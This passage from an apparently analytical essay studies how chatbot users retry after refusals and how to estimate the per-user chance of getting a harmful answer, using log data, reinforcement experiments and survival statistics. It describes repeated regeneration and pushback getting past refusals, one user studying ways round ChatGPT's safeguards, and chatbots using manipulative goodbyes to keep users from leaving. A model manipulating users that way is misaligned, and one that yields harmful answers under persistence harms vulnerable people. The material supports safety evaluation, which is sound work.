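An experiment without users could separate these causes. The evaluator would randomly assign each refused prompt to be resent either below the refusal or in a new conversation, using the same model throughout. If the gap remained, interface designers would have good reason to treat the two kinds of retry differently.

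### Whose retries these are

The story requests went to older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and o1-mini. Current models may differ in which requests they refuse and how consistently they refuse them. Someone who wants another chapter may also persist differently from someone who wants instructions for fraud.

WildChat's users weren't typical either. They found the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing machine-learning models, and didn't need an account. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits with prohibited content. Just 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Among users with at least two such conversations, 42% of a typical user's opening prompts were repetitive, compared with 85% for the ten most prolific users. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the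 share of conversations involving fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. Estimates of how often people retry could change just as much depending on whether they average over users or over prompts.

It is uncertain which conversations came from the same user, because WildChat identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses. Deshmukh and colleagues merged addresses that had sent closely matching prompts, which gave 2,583 inferred users with at least one tree. One of them had 5,560 trees, or 23% of the total. That might be a single person on several networks, but the method would also merge people who had copied a prompt from the same forum, making their separate first tries look like one person's retries.

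### Students who reworded and students who left

People who don't resend a request may reword it or give up, and a small study of students found both. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates who donated their full chat histories, covering December 2022 to January 2024. In about 7% of the labeled turns, ChatGPT said it couldn't do something, mostly because of product limits, such as having no web access, rather than for safety reasons.

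One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question about why it was qualified. It replied that it had no personal qualifications, so the student asked how to answer the question. ChatGPT gave an outline and then a sample answer. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a coloring book, which ChatGPT couldn't see. The student replied with an insult and left.

The statistics don't show which response was more common. Weeks with more of these "I can't" replies tended to be followed by weeks with less use, but the replies were also associated with a much lower risk of quitting. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students who reworded their prompts kept using ChatGPT while others left. That fits the two examples, but the result on quitting is very weak evidence. The model behind it has 23 predictors and only 36 students, and it counts students as having quit after their last donated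 message, even if they used ChatGPT again the next day.

### Data on the regenerate button

Very little data has been published on how people use the regenerate button, and none of the studies here reports how many times in a row users press it after a refusal. The most relevant figures are old and come from Chai, an app for chatting with fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) defines a "retry rate" as the share of responses that users regenerated at least once. It reports that choosing more engaging responses lowered this rate by about 8%, but doesn't give the rate itself. The measure also doesn't distinguish between a response regenerated once and one regenerated twenty times.

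Irvine and colleagues also released 50 million partial conversations, each labelled to show whether the user asked for a regeneration. Researchers could use these to calculate the basic rate for Chai in early 2023. That rate would mostly reflect bored or dissatisfied users of a small model, and researchers could learn little from it about refusals by a current model.

Surveys don't show how often people try again after a refusal. Barry and Hines (2026), in *Mutable Transcripts*, asked 17 people, nearly all technology professionals, what they do when they want to change an earlier message. Participants could choose several answers. Sixteen said they send a follow-up, twelve copy the old prompt and send a modified version, six edit the message in place and four start a new chat. The question was about correcting their own input, not about refusals, and regenerating wasn't among the answers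 offered.

### What a provider should log

A provider can measure retries much better than outside researchers, because it has user accounts and can record each try as it happens. Every response needs an identifier, a time, and a link to the response it replaced or followed. The log should also record whether the user regenerated, edited, resent the text or started a new conversation, because the text alone can't show this. Deshmukh and colleagues, for example, counted identical repeats as regenerations, although a user could have pasted the prompt again. Products also differ in what they allow. Gemini, unlike ChatGPT and Claude, lets users edit only their latest message, according to Barry and Hines.

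The provider could catch retries in new conversations by comparing each prompt with recent ones from the same account and giving matching prompts a shared request identifier. Looser matching would catch more rewordings but also link unrelated requests, so someone should check a sample by hand. Keeping the identifiers but deleting the text sooner would reduce the risk to privacy.

*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* shows what happens without such links.

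In a 2026 study of a creative assistant, some users left the chat before exporting their work and were logged as having given up, because the export fell in a different session. Attaching an identifier to the export fixed the error. Chat users also appeared to rephrase their requests more often than people using a search gallery (44.4% against 33.1%), but most of them had seen a result and wanted to change it. A log of retries therefore has to include whether the previous response was a refusal.

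The provider also needs to know when and why each person stopped. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, and Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of that length, where users hadn't chosen to stop. For everyone else, the log should record signs that the user accepted the last response, such as copying it or asking a follow-up question. These signs can miss a satisfied user who reads the answer and closes the window. A conversation that ends in a refusal is a clearer sign that the user gave up, though they may have gone to another chatbot.

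An average number of tries would hide the few people who go on for a very long time. On one day in 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1% had more than 5,000. Simply counting tries is also misleading, because people usually stop once they get an answer. It's better to calculate, after each refusal in a row, what share of people try again. In this invented example, 1,000 people get a refusal on their first try:

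| Refusals in a row | People who reached this point | People who tried again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 3 | 90 | 63 | 70% |

Only 6.3% of the 1,000 people made a fourth try, but 130 others had stopped because they got an answer on the second or third. Multiplying the three shares gives an estimate that 12.6% would have made a fourth try if the model had refused every time. This assumes that the people who got an answer would otherwise have kept trying at the same rate as those who didn't. People who give up easily leave first, so the rising shares don't show that refusals make people more persistent.

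## Testing whether unpredictable refusals make people persist

People often compare chatbots to slot machines, which pay out after an unpredictable number of plays. If the comparison holds, users of a model that refuses inconsistently could learn to keep trying. Comparing two models at the same number of tries would then understate the difference between them, because users of the less consistent model would also try more times.

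Nobody seems to have tested whether unpredictable refusals make chatbot users persist. The evidence comes from pigeons and gamblers, and most of it fits a simpler explanation, that another try takes very little effort or money and might work.

### Fixed, variable and random ratios

In psychology, a schedule of reinforcement is a rule for when an action earns a reward. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957) defines the two basic types that depend on counting actions. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of actions, such as every fifth one. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number changes unpredictably from one reward to the next, within limits and around a chosen average.

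A random-ratio schedule gives every action the same chance of a reward, so the wait for one has no upper limit. Gambling works this way, as James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016) explain in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*.

Regenerating a response is also a random-ratio schedule, provided that the chance of success, p, is the same on every try. The chance that the first success comes on try n is

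(1 − p)^(n − 1) × p

The user always makes at least one try. With probability 1 − p it fails and the user is back where they started, so the average number of tries, M, satisfies M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p. If p is 20%, the average is five tries, but 33% of users would still have no answer after five and 11% would have none after ten. Someone who has just had ten refusals would still need five more tries on average.

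Real use differs from this in two ways. A pigeon can keep earning food from the same key, while a user who gets an answer has little reason to ask again, so any habit of retrying would have to build up over many requests. Requests also differ in θ, so each refusal is evidence that the request is one of the harder ones, and the chance of success, given what the user knows, falls with each failed try.

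### What Ferster and Skinner's pigeons did

Ferster and Skinner kept pigeons below their normal weight and gave them food for pecking a key. One of their variable-ratio schedules required from 1 to 720 pecks per reward, with an average of about 360. When they switched a bird from this schedule to a fixed 360 pecks, it began to pause after each reward, and in the third session it made only 250 pecks in the last 70 minutes. Switching back removed the longer pauses. A second bird paused even more on the fixed schedule.

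This suggests that unpredictability keeps pigeons working steadily while the rewards continue. The result comes from two birds, without statistics. One of them once paused for more than an hour on the variable schedule too.

Their more careful experiment compared food that depended on the number of pecks with food that depended on time. They linked two boxes so that whenever one bird earned food on a variable-ratio schedule, food became available for the next peck in the other box. Both birds got food equally often, but only the first could get it sooner by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the first bird was making two to three pecks a second and its partner slightly less than one. By the 29th session, the first bird was pecking in runs of about 75, with pauses of one to two minutes between them, which averaged 0.5 to 0.9 pecks a second, close to its partner's rate. In a second pair,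 the variable-ratio bird at first stopped pecking altogether, and later pecked at roughly its partner's rate.

Psychologists call what happens after rewards stop extinction, and writers on technology often claim that variable-ratio schedules produce greater resistance to it than fixed ones. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes this claim, for example. But Ferster and Skinner reported "fairly rapid extinction" after variable ratios. They were comparing it with extinction after rewards at unpredictable times, when one bird made 18,000 pecks at a slowly falling rate. They didn't compare it with extinction after a fixed ratio.

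A textbook caption from Macmillan extends the results on steady responding to people, but the data in its graph come from pigeons.

### Persistence after the rewards stop

A better-supported finding is that people and animals persist longer after rewards stop if the action had been rewarded only some of the time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, reports that it occurs in many species and under a wide range of conditions.

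James and colleagues tested it on 122 people with a simulated slot machine. The machine paid out on either 30% or 70% of gambles, with a wait of 3 or 10 seconds between rounds. Once players had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning, and for the next 50 rounds they could gamble or skip. The second column below comes from the published regression, and the third is that figure multiplied by the earlier win rate, which gives the number of wins players had missed.

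| Earlier win rate and wait | Gambles after wins stopped | Wins missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 10 seconds | about 26 | 7.7 |
| 30%, 3 seconds | about 19 | 5.8 |
| 70%, 10 seconds | about 6 | 4.5 |
| 70%, 3 seconds | about 8 | 5.9 |

Players who had won less often made two to four times as many gambles. Practice may explain part of the difference, since they needed roughly three times as many rounds to reach £10. James and colleagues also excluded three people in the first group who quit almost as soon as they had £10, which slightly raised that group's figure. The effect is too large for either problem to explain easily.

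However, wins were unpredictable at both rates, so the experiment shows the effect of rarer rewards but not the effect of unpredictability. The studies that James and colleagues cite on unpredictability have conflicting results. One found no difference between fixed, variable and random ratios in animals, while more recent work suggests that random ratios produce more persistence than fixed ones, particularly when rewards are very rare.

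The last column of the table suggests an explanation. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes the idea that persistence depends on how many expected rewards fail to arrive. Someone used to winning 70% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of losing five times in a row, so five losses are strong evidence that something has changed. Someone used to winning 30% of the time would need about 17 losses for equally strong evidence. The two groups with the short wait gave up after almost the same number of missed wins. Ferster and Skinner's birds fit this pattern too. After training with an average of 110, 173 or 360 pecks per reward, they slowed sharply after about 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000 unrewarded pecks respectively, or between 22 and 29 missed rewards each time.

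*Avian Emotions* gives another explanation. Animals rewarded only occasionally learn to carry on after a failure, so a long run of failures is less of a change for them. A chatbot user who has often succeeded on the third or fourth try would be in the same position.

### Near-misses and partly helpful refusals

A near-miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. Many gambling researchers still believe that near-misses keep people playing. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats the claim that they work best when they occur on about 30% of plays, and *Autonomic responses during Gambling* cites three experiments for it.

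The evidence is much weaker than this suggests, as Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) show in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*. The 30% figure comes from an experiment by Kassinove and Schare in which players saw near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays. After the wins stopped, the groups made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more plays, respectively. The spread within each group was larger than its average, so a few very persistent people could have produced the difference. A later team tried to reproduce the result in three experiments, but only one showed any effect, and in that one the most effective rate was 66%.

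The other two experiments don't support the 30% claim well either. In one, by MacLin and colleagues, players persisted most at 45%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. In the other, by Côté and colleagues, people played longer when they kept seeing near-misses, but a near-miss had come before every win in the first phase. Unlike on a real slot machine, a player who saw a near-miss had a 75% chance of winning next time.

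In their own test, Pisklak and colleagues had students play 300 times on a machine that paid out 20% of the time, then replaced the wins with near-misses for some students and with less win-like losses for others. Among the 178 students who played on, the two groups didn't differ significantly. But the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one, and the method may not be sensitive enough to detect an effect. In a separate experiment, even a signal that pigeons clearly associated with food didn't make them persist once the food stopped.

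A partly helpful refusal, such as one that explains a topic in general terms but withholds the details, resembles a near-miss on a slot machine. A near-miss carries no information about the next play, though, while a partial answer may show that the model is close to complying. If requests that get partial answers also have a higher θ, trying again after one is a reasonable response to evidence, as in Côté's experiment. A partial answer could also satisfy the user and end the retries. A provider could check both possibilities by labeling refusals in its logs as full or partial, then comparing how often users try again after each kind and how often the next try succeeds.

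### What studies of chatbots have measured

Shen and Yoon's 2025 paper on "dark addiction patterns" contains the most direct statement of the slot-machine idea in chatbot research. It lists features of chatbot interfaces that could encourage addictive use, including random responses, empathetic and agreeable replies, notifications, and showing text immediately. The paper offers a theory about these features and doesn't measure how randomness affects users.

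In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) then analyzed 334 Reddit entries from people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They coded which design features people blamed, using the earlier list as a guide. Customization came up 32 times and the limitless nature of chatbots 27 times. None of their nine categories was random or variable responses, although one person blamed the variety of new responses.

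In contrast, Shen and colleagues' main explanation, the "AI Genie", is that people get hooked because a chatbot gives them exactly what they want with minimal effort. This is closer to a reward every time than to an occasional one. Two of the entries mention restrictions. One person, frustrated by Character.AI's filter, moved to chatbots without filters, while another spent a lot of time studying how to get past ChatGPT's safety features.

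These entries can't rule out an effect of unpredictable refusals, because people may not notice what keeps them trying. The sample is also limited to people who already believed they had a problem. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics question whether "chatbot addiction" is a valid concept.

Other research on manipulative design deals with features other than refusals. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a 2025 study in which chatbots used manipulative goodbyes when users tried to leave. Such goodbyes could lengthen a conversation even if the chatbot never refused a request.

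*Worth the Wait?* (2026) comes closest to the kind of experiment needed. It uses logs from a public platform for comparing chatbots. Between March and May 2026, the platform randomly replayed stored answers to some opening prompts instead of generating new ones. The replays appeared faster, so the researchers could study how timing affected people's judgments and use. They didn't study refusals, but a live service could randomly assign those in the same way.

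### When another try is worth making

People may also retry simply because it makes sense. If an answer is worth B to the user, a try costs c, and the user thinks it has a chance p of working, another try is worth making whenever

p × B > c

If an answer would save someone ten minutes and a try takes ten seconds, trying again is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 1.7%. In Deshmukh and colleagues' story data, about a third of resends after a refusal got past it, so those users had good reason to try again.

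If p were known and constant, a user whose first try was worthwhile should keep trying until one succeeded. In practice, people learn from refusals. Suppose a user knows that, after a first refusal, half of all requests will never get an answer and the other half have a 50% chance on each try. The first retry has a 25% chance of success. After three failed retries, the chance on the next one falls to 5.6%, and after five it is 1.5%, so this user should stop.

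This account also predicts the partial reinforcement effect, because someone used to rare successes needs more failures to conclude that trying has become pointless. The laboratory results are therefore poor evidence for a habit that operates regardless of the odds. In the experiments by James and colleagues and by Pisklak and colleagues, players made money on average until the wins stopped, so it was sensible to keep playing for a while afterward. People keep playing real slot machines even though they lose money on average, which is better evidence that something beyond expected gain motivates them. But enjoyment and mistaken beliefs about the odds could explain some of this persistence.

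If users retry because of the odds of success, a clear and truthful notice from the provider that a request will never get an answer should end most retries, but if they have formed a habit, some would carry on anyway. In both cases, the number of tries depends partly on how consistently the model refuses, so a retry distribution measured on one model may not apply to its successor.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

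The obvious experiment is to give people either predictable or unpredictable refusals, then refuse every request and count how many more times they try. This would show whether unpredictability increases persistence, but not why. Someone used to getting an answer on exactly the fifth try knows by the sixth that the rule has changed. Someone with a 20% chance on each try would see five refusals in a row about a third of the time, and would need 14 before the run became less than 5% likely. People could therefore try more after unpredictable refusals just because the change takes longer to detect.

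To separate them, the experimenter also has to change what people believe about the next try. Participants could solve word puzzles with clues from a chatbot, earning 20 cents for each clue they obtain and paying one cent per try. Software would decide when to refuse and always use the same wording, so the text wouldn't hint at the odds. One group would get each clue on the fifth try, and another would have a 20% chance on every try. A third group would get every clue on the first try, to measure persistence without a history of refusals. Everyone could skip a puzzle at any time.

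After 40 clues, the software would refuse permanently. It would tell half of each group that no further try on this puzzle could succeed, and give the other half no sign that anything had changed.

| After refusals become permanent | If retrying is a learned habit | If people weigh the expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | More tries after random refusals than after fixed ones | The same |
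| Truthful notice | Still more tries after random refusals | Almost no tries in either group |

The notice should appear only once, because participants who saw it many times during training could learn to stop at it by habit, much as Ferster and Skinner's pigeons learned which key color went with which schedule. The experimenter would also need to ask some participants how likely they thought the next try was to work, because people who keep trying because they don't believe the notice would look the same as people who keep trying out of habit.

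A second test is to change the price. If a try suddenly costs five cents, a 20% chance of winning 20 cents is no longer worth it. People who weigh the expected benefit should stop at once, while people acting out of habit would stop more gradually.

The experiment would need many people. Pisklak and colleagues aimed for at least 128 after exclusions, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. They recruited 296 because they expected many to leave early, and 40% never reached the phase without wins. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many people, or more than 500 after exclusions. Dropouts could also bias the result, since impatient people may be more likely to leave the group with random refusals. Paying everyone to finish the training would reduce that problem. As with a provider's logs, the analysis should compare the share of people still trying after each refusal,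 not the average number of tries.

If the results differed clearly among people who believed the notice, that would be good evidence for a habit. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because an hour of puzzles may be too short to form a habit. Ferster and Skinner ran some schedules for 60 sessions, and many people use chatbots every day for years. A provider could run the test over several weeks with harmless requests and users who had agreed to take part. Even then, someone who wants a puzzle clue may give up much sooner than someone who wants help with a crime.

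## Calculating the chance that a user gets a harmful answer

If a model gives a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, anywhere from 1% to most of the people who ask may get one, depending on how many times they try. This share, the per-user failure probability, depends on the users' behavior as well as the model's. It is simple to calculate, but the inputs are easy to get wrong, because people stop when they get what they want and the most persistent users may ask for different things from everyone else.

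### Which users, and over what period

The share of users who have received at least one harmful answer grows with the length of the period, so it means little unless the evaluator states the period. The evaluator also has to choose which users to count. Counting all users shows how common the harm is, while counting only those who made a request that the model should refuse shows how well the safeguards work. If 2% of users make such a request in a month and 3.5% of them get a harmful answer, the monthly figure for all users is 0.07%.

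The share of users who get a harmful answer can depend heavily on which users are counted. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of the answers in their health conversations. In India, 189 people had at least one conversation that Gemini rated high-risk. They made up 58.3% of the 324 people who had discussed health with ChatGPT, but only 33.9% of all 557 Indian participants. Both figures cover each person's whole history, which could go back to December 2022, so neither is comparable with a weekly rate.

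### The formula

For the chosen period and population, the per-user failure probability is

1 − E[∏ᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^(Kᵢ)]

- i numbers the requests that one user makes during the period.
- θᵢ is the chance that a single response to request i is harmful.
- Kᵢ is the number of tries the user would make at request i if none of them worked.
- (1 − θᵢ)^(Kᵢ) is the chance that all of those tries turn out harmless.
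- ∏ multiplies these chances over the user's requests, which gives the chance that the user gets no harmful answer at all.
- E averages that result over the users in the population.

Suppose a user has three requests. The user tries the first, with a θ of 0.1%, once; the second, with a θ of 1%, three times; and the third, with a θ of 5%, ten times. The chance of no harmful answer is 0.999 × 0.99³ × 0.95¹⁰, or 58.0%, so the chance of at least one is 42.0%. For the third request alone, it would be 40.1%.

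Jones and colleagues use the same product to calculate what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of n requests once. Their version has no exponents because it assumes no retries, and it covers one set of requests instead of averaging over users.

The averaging has to come last. If an evaluator averages the number of tries first and then applies the formula, the result is too high whenever some people try far more than others. The health data show how large the error can be. The simple formula in this table gives every user the average number of conversations and every conversation the average risk:

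| Country | Health conversations per user | High-risk conversations | Users affected, simple formula | Users affected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19.6 | 21.5% | 99.1% | 58.3% |
| Brazil | 28.4 | 22.3% | 99.9% | 58.5% |
| Nigeria | 18.7 | 20.6% | 98.7% | 51.6% |
| Pakistan | 14.8 | 26.3% | 98.9% | 61.7% |

Uneven use probably explains most of the gap. The median Indian user had only four health conversations, and four conversations at 21.5% each would give a 62% chance of at least one high-risk conversation. Risk also varied by topic. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or existing conditions were high-risk, against 8% to 12% of those about general health information. The arithmetic is the same for separate conversations like these as for retries.

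### An example with one request per user

Suppose each user makes one request that the model should refuse, and that 80% of users try once, 15% would try up to 5 times and 5% would try up to 50 times. The table compares two models that each fail on 1% of first tries on average. For one, θ is 1% for every request. For the other, θ follows the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution from the extrapolation examples, which concentrates the risk in a few requests.

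| Tries the user would make | Share of users | Chance if every θ is 1% | Chance if θ varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| 50 | 5% | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| All users | 100% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

In the first case, the most persistent 5% of users make up 56% of the people who get a harmful answer (1.97 of the 3.51 percentage points). In the second case they make up 37%, because many of their extra tries go to requests that the model will almost never answer harmfully. Assuming that everyone makes the average of 4.05 tries would have given 4.0% in the first case instead of 3.51%.

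The result also depends on how persistent the top group is, which is the hardest thing to measure. If these users make 500 tries instead of 50, the result rises from 3.5% to 6.5% with a constant θ, but only from 2.3% to 3.1% when θ varies. Misjudging how persistent they are therefore changes the result less if a few requests carry most of the risk.

### What happens when people stop

Kᵢ is the maximum number of times user i would try, and the user may stop sooner. Someone prepared to try 50 times who gets a harmful answer on the third try has a K of 50, but the log shows three tries. Using the logged number in the formula would lower the figure for the most persistent group from 39.5% to 31.9%, because the users who get a harmful answer soonest have the shortest sequences.

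Stopping also distorts the estimate of θ. In the varying-risk example, 1% of first tries produce a harmful answer. If every user stops at their first harmful answer, a log of all tries would show a failure rate of only 0.6%, because users stop retrying the risky requests early but keep retrying the safe ones and getting refusals. An evaluator should therefore estimate θ from a test with a fixed number of draws per request, and use the log to estimate how long people persist.

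People also stop retrying when a safe answer satisfies them. If each try has a 1% chance of a harmful answer and a 10% chance of a satisfying safe one, someone willing to try 50 times has a 9.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with 39.5% if safe answers never made them stop. A model that explains what it safely can may therefore protect people who would have kept retrying after a flat refusal. The simple product leaves out this effect because it treats K as fixed before the first response.

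### When the most persistent users ask for riskier things

In the worked example, persistent and casual users made the same kinds of request. Suppose instead that the most persistent 5% make requests with a θ of 5%, and that everyone else's requests have a θ slightly below 0.8%, which keeps the average at 1%. The per-user chance of a harmful answer rises from 3.5% to 5.8%. If the persistent users' requests have a θ of only 0.1%, it falls to 1.9%. The average risk per request and the distribution of tries are the same in all three cases.

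Some evidence links persistence to subject matter. Among people who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, Deshmukh and colleagues found an explicit prompt in 42% of the edit trees with five to nine prompts and in 76% of those with 50 or more. This makes it hard to defend the assumption that persistence and θ are unrelated, although it doesn't show that persistent users face a higher θ, since an explicit story isn't necessarily harmful.

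Evaluators can address this problem by estimating θ and K together for each type of request, then averaging the results. If they only have a benchmark and an unrelated study of retries, they should calculate the figure under several assumptions, as above, and report the range.

The same answer may also be riskier for one user than for another. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their judge the health details that each user had revealed in earlier conversations, the share of Indian conversations that it rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.4%. These figures cover only conversations with such a history, which were riskier to begin with. For advice of this kind, θ depends on both the request and the user, so anonymous test prompts will underestimate it for vulnerable people.

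### When one try changes the next

If the user edits the request or argues, each try needs its own chance, and (1 − θᵢ)^(Kᵢ) becomes

∏ⱼ (1 − θᵢⱼ)

where θᵢⱼ is the chance that try j at request i is harmful, given that the earlier tries weren't.

The chance of a harmful answer can depend on how the user replies. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, varying the teenager's replies within the same scenarios. Without a system prompt written for teenagers, failures to keep within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than 80% of the chatbots when the teenager pushed back on an answer.

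As a rough illustration, suppose a first answer fails 5% of the time and each answer after a push fails 16% of the time. The chance of at least one failure in five tries is then 52.7%, compared with 22.6% if every answer failed 5% of the time. The 5% rate is invented, and repeated pushing may not keep the failure rate at 16%.

A shared classifier (a filter that screens many tries or many users) can have the opposite effect. Suppose it blocks the same 90% of harmful requests every time they are sent, and the other 10% reach a model with a θ of 10%. The average chance per response is still 1%, but 50 tries produce a harmful answer for only 9.9% of requests, and the figure for the whole example population falls from 3.5% to 1.9%.

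Tries can also affect each other across conversations. ChatGPT's safety summaries may make a new chat less likely to fail after a worrying one. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. If it does, a fixed θ would become a worse assumption in those areas.

### Estimating the figure from logs

An evaluator may not need the formula for a product that isn't about to change. If a log links all of each user's tries and a judge has graded every response, the evaluator can count the share of users who got at least one harmful response. That count is correct apart from grading errors. The formula is useful for predicting how a new model or a different retry limit would change that share.

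Calculating the chance that a user gets a harmful answer takes care because most sequences of tries end without one. Statisticians call these sequences censored, because a harmful answer might have come after the last recorded try, but we don't know when, or whether it would have come at all. Dropping them would leave only the sequences that produced a harmful answer, which would greatly overstate the risk. Treating them as permanently safe would understate the risk from further tries.

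The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics, counts each sequence of tries until it ends. For each try, the evaluator divides the number of people who got a harmful answer by the number who made that try. In the invented log of 1,000 people who got a refusal, 100 of the 300 who tried again got an answer, as did 30 of the 120 who tried a third time. If the model should have refused every request, the chances of a harmful answer on the two retries were 33.3% and 25%. The estimated share of people who would get no harmful answer on either retry is (1 − 0.333) × (1 − 0.25), or 50%.

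So if nobody had given up, half of these people would have got a harmful answer within two retries. In fact only 130 of the 1,000, or 13%, did. Someone who reports the 50% as a per-user rate has described a population in which everyone is persistent. To recover the 13%, the evaluator has to put back the shares who tried again, 30% after the first refusal and 60% after the second:

0.30 × 0.333 + 0.30 × 0.667 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.13

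The first term covers people who succeed on the first retry, and the second covers those who fail on the first retry but succeed on the next. Written this way, the calculation can also forecast the effect of a new model. If the model halved both chances and people retried as before, 6.9% would get a harmful answer.

Kaplan–Meier relies on the strong assumption that people who gave up would have had the same chance of getting a harmful answer on the next try as those who carried on. This may be wrong, since a user who gets a nearly complete answer might continue because success looks close, while one who gets a flat refusal might leave. Without the assumption, the log only shows that between 13% and 91% of users would have got a harmful answer within two retries. The lower figure applies if none of the 780 people who gave up would have succeeded, and the higher if all of them would have. Separate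 estimates for each type of request and refusal make the assumption more believable, but can't prove it.

With several such factors, a regression is easier to manage than many separate curves. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses one to study when AI agents end a 20-step task by making a claim, and treats agents that never do so as censored at step 20. The model is

log(hᵢ(t) / (1 − hᵢ(t))) = αₜ + Xᵢ·β

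where hᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i makes its first claim at step t, having made none before, αₜ lets that chance differ from step to step, and Xᵢ·β adds the effects of the model and the experimental conditions. For retries, t would be the number of the try and the event a harmful answer. Xᵢ could include the type of request, and the evaluator could let it change from try to try to record whether the user regenerated, edited or opened a new chat. Ordinary software for logistic regression can fit this from a table with one row per try.

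A test without users makes censoring much easier to handle, because the tester decides when to stop. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) limit the number of tries for each prompt before seeing any responses to it, so the limit can't depend on those responses. They then predict the fewest tries a new prompt should need to produce an unsafe response. A model trained on earlier prompts makes the initial prediction, which they adjust using a separate set of prompts so that, for 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes no sooner than predicted. On Llama 3.2 1B, with about 30 million generated responses, the adjusted predictions held for close to 90% of prompts.

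Davidov and colleagues' guarantee suits retrying because it doesn't require tries to be independent. However, it requires new prompts to resemble the old ones, and it holds only on average over all the new prompts. They warn that it may fail for a selected group of prompts. The requests of the most persistent users could be such a group.

### Simulating users

If no suitable log exists, or if the product hasn't launched, the evaluator can simulate the users:

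1. Draw a user type, which sets how many requests the user makes and how readily they give up.
2. Draw the requests, allowing persistent users to have a different mix.
3. Draw a response to the first request, either from the real model or by using its measured θ.
4. After each refusal, choose whether the user leaves, regenerates, rewords or opens a new chat.
5. Stop at the first harmful answer, a satisfying safe one or the user's limit, then move on to the next request.
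6. Count the share of simulated users who got at least one harmful answer.

This calculation takes little work once θ has been measured, but the test set may not include the riskiest requests in real use. Jones and colleagues therefore draw most values of θ from the m requests they tested. They draw the top 1/m of values from their forecast of the extremes.

To simulate users who reword or argue, an evaluator can have another language model write their messages. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) has a model play users who each react to the conversation so far in one specified way, such as rewording the request without adding a reason, or stalling without adding anything new. Because each behavior is simulated separately, the evaluator can mix them in the proportions found in real logs. Without such data, the evaluator has to guess the proportions, and running 100,000 simulated users only gives a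 more precise estimate of what would happen if those guesses were right.

### Confidence intervals

Tries by the same user aren't independent, so the evaluator should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole users. A bootstrap draws users at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample has as many users as the original. Each time a user is drawn, all of their requests and tries are included. The evaluator recalculates the figure for a few thousand of these samples and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

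Deshmukh and colleagues resampled their users 300 times to see which of their results on wording depended on particular people. They needed to resample users rather than individual edit trees because one inferred user accounted for 23% of the trees. If the trees were resampled separately, that user's trees would make up about 23% of nearly every sample, and the results would look stable. Resampling users leaves that person out of about 37% of the samples and includes them twice or more in about 26%, so the interval reflects how much the results depend on them.

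With 1,000 users like those in the worked example, about 35 (3.5%) would get a harmful answer, with an interval of roughly 2.4% to 4.7%. About 20 of the 35 would be among just 50 highly persistent users. If θ comes from a separate test, the evaluator also has to resample the test requests, each with all of its draws, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in θ.

The bootstrap fails when no user in the sample got a harmful answer, because every resample then gives zero. The 3/n rule still works if n is the number of users, so if none of 1,000 users got a harmful answer, the upper limit is about 0.3%. Resampling users also doesn't account for events that affect many users at once. If a filter breaks for one day during a week-long study, thousands of users may get harmful answers, but these aren't independent failures because they share one cause. Collecting data over many days and resampling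 by day as well as by user would give a more accurate interval.

### From a rate to a number of people

Multiplying the per-user probability by the number of users gives the expected number of people affected. OpenAI said in 2026 that its models reach more than a billion active users, as CTV News reported. Suppose a service of that size had the invented rates above, with 2% of users making one request each that the model should refuse:

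| Group | People | Chance of a harmful answer | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 billion | 0.07% | 702,000 |
| Users with such a request | 20 million | 3.5% | 702,000 |
| Those who would try up to 50 times | 1 million | 39.5% | 395,000 |

The mean risk across all users is only 0.07%, but one group of a million people has a risk more than 500 times as high. A company that reported only the mean could also lower it by attracting more users who never ask for anything harmful, without making the model any safer.

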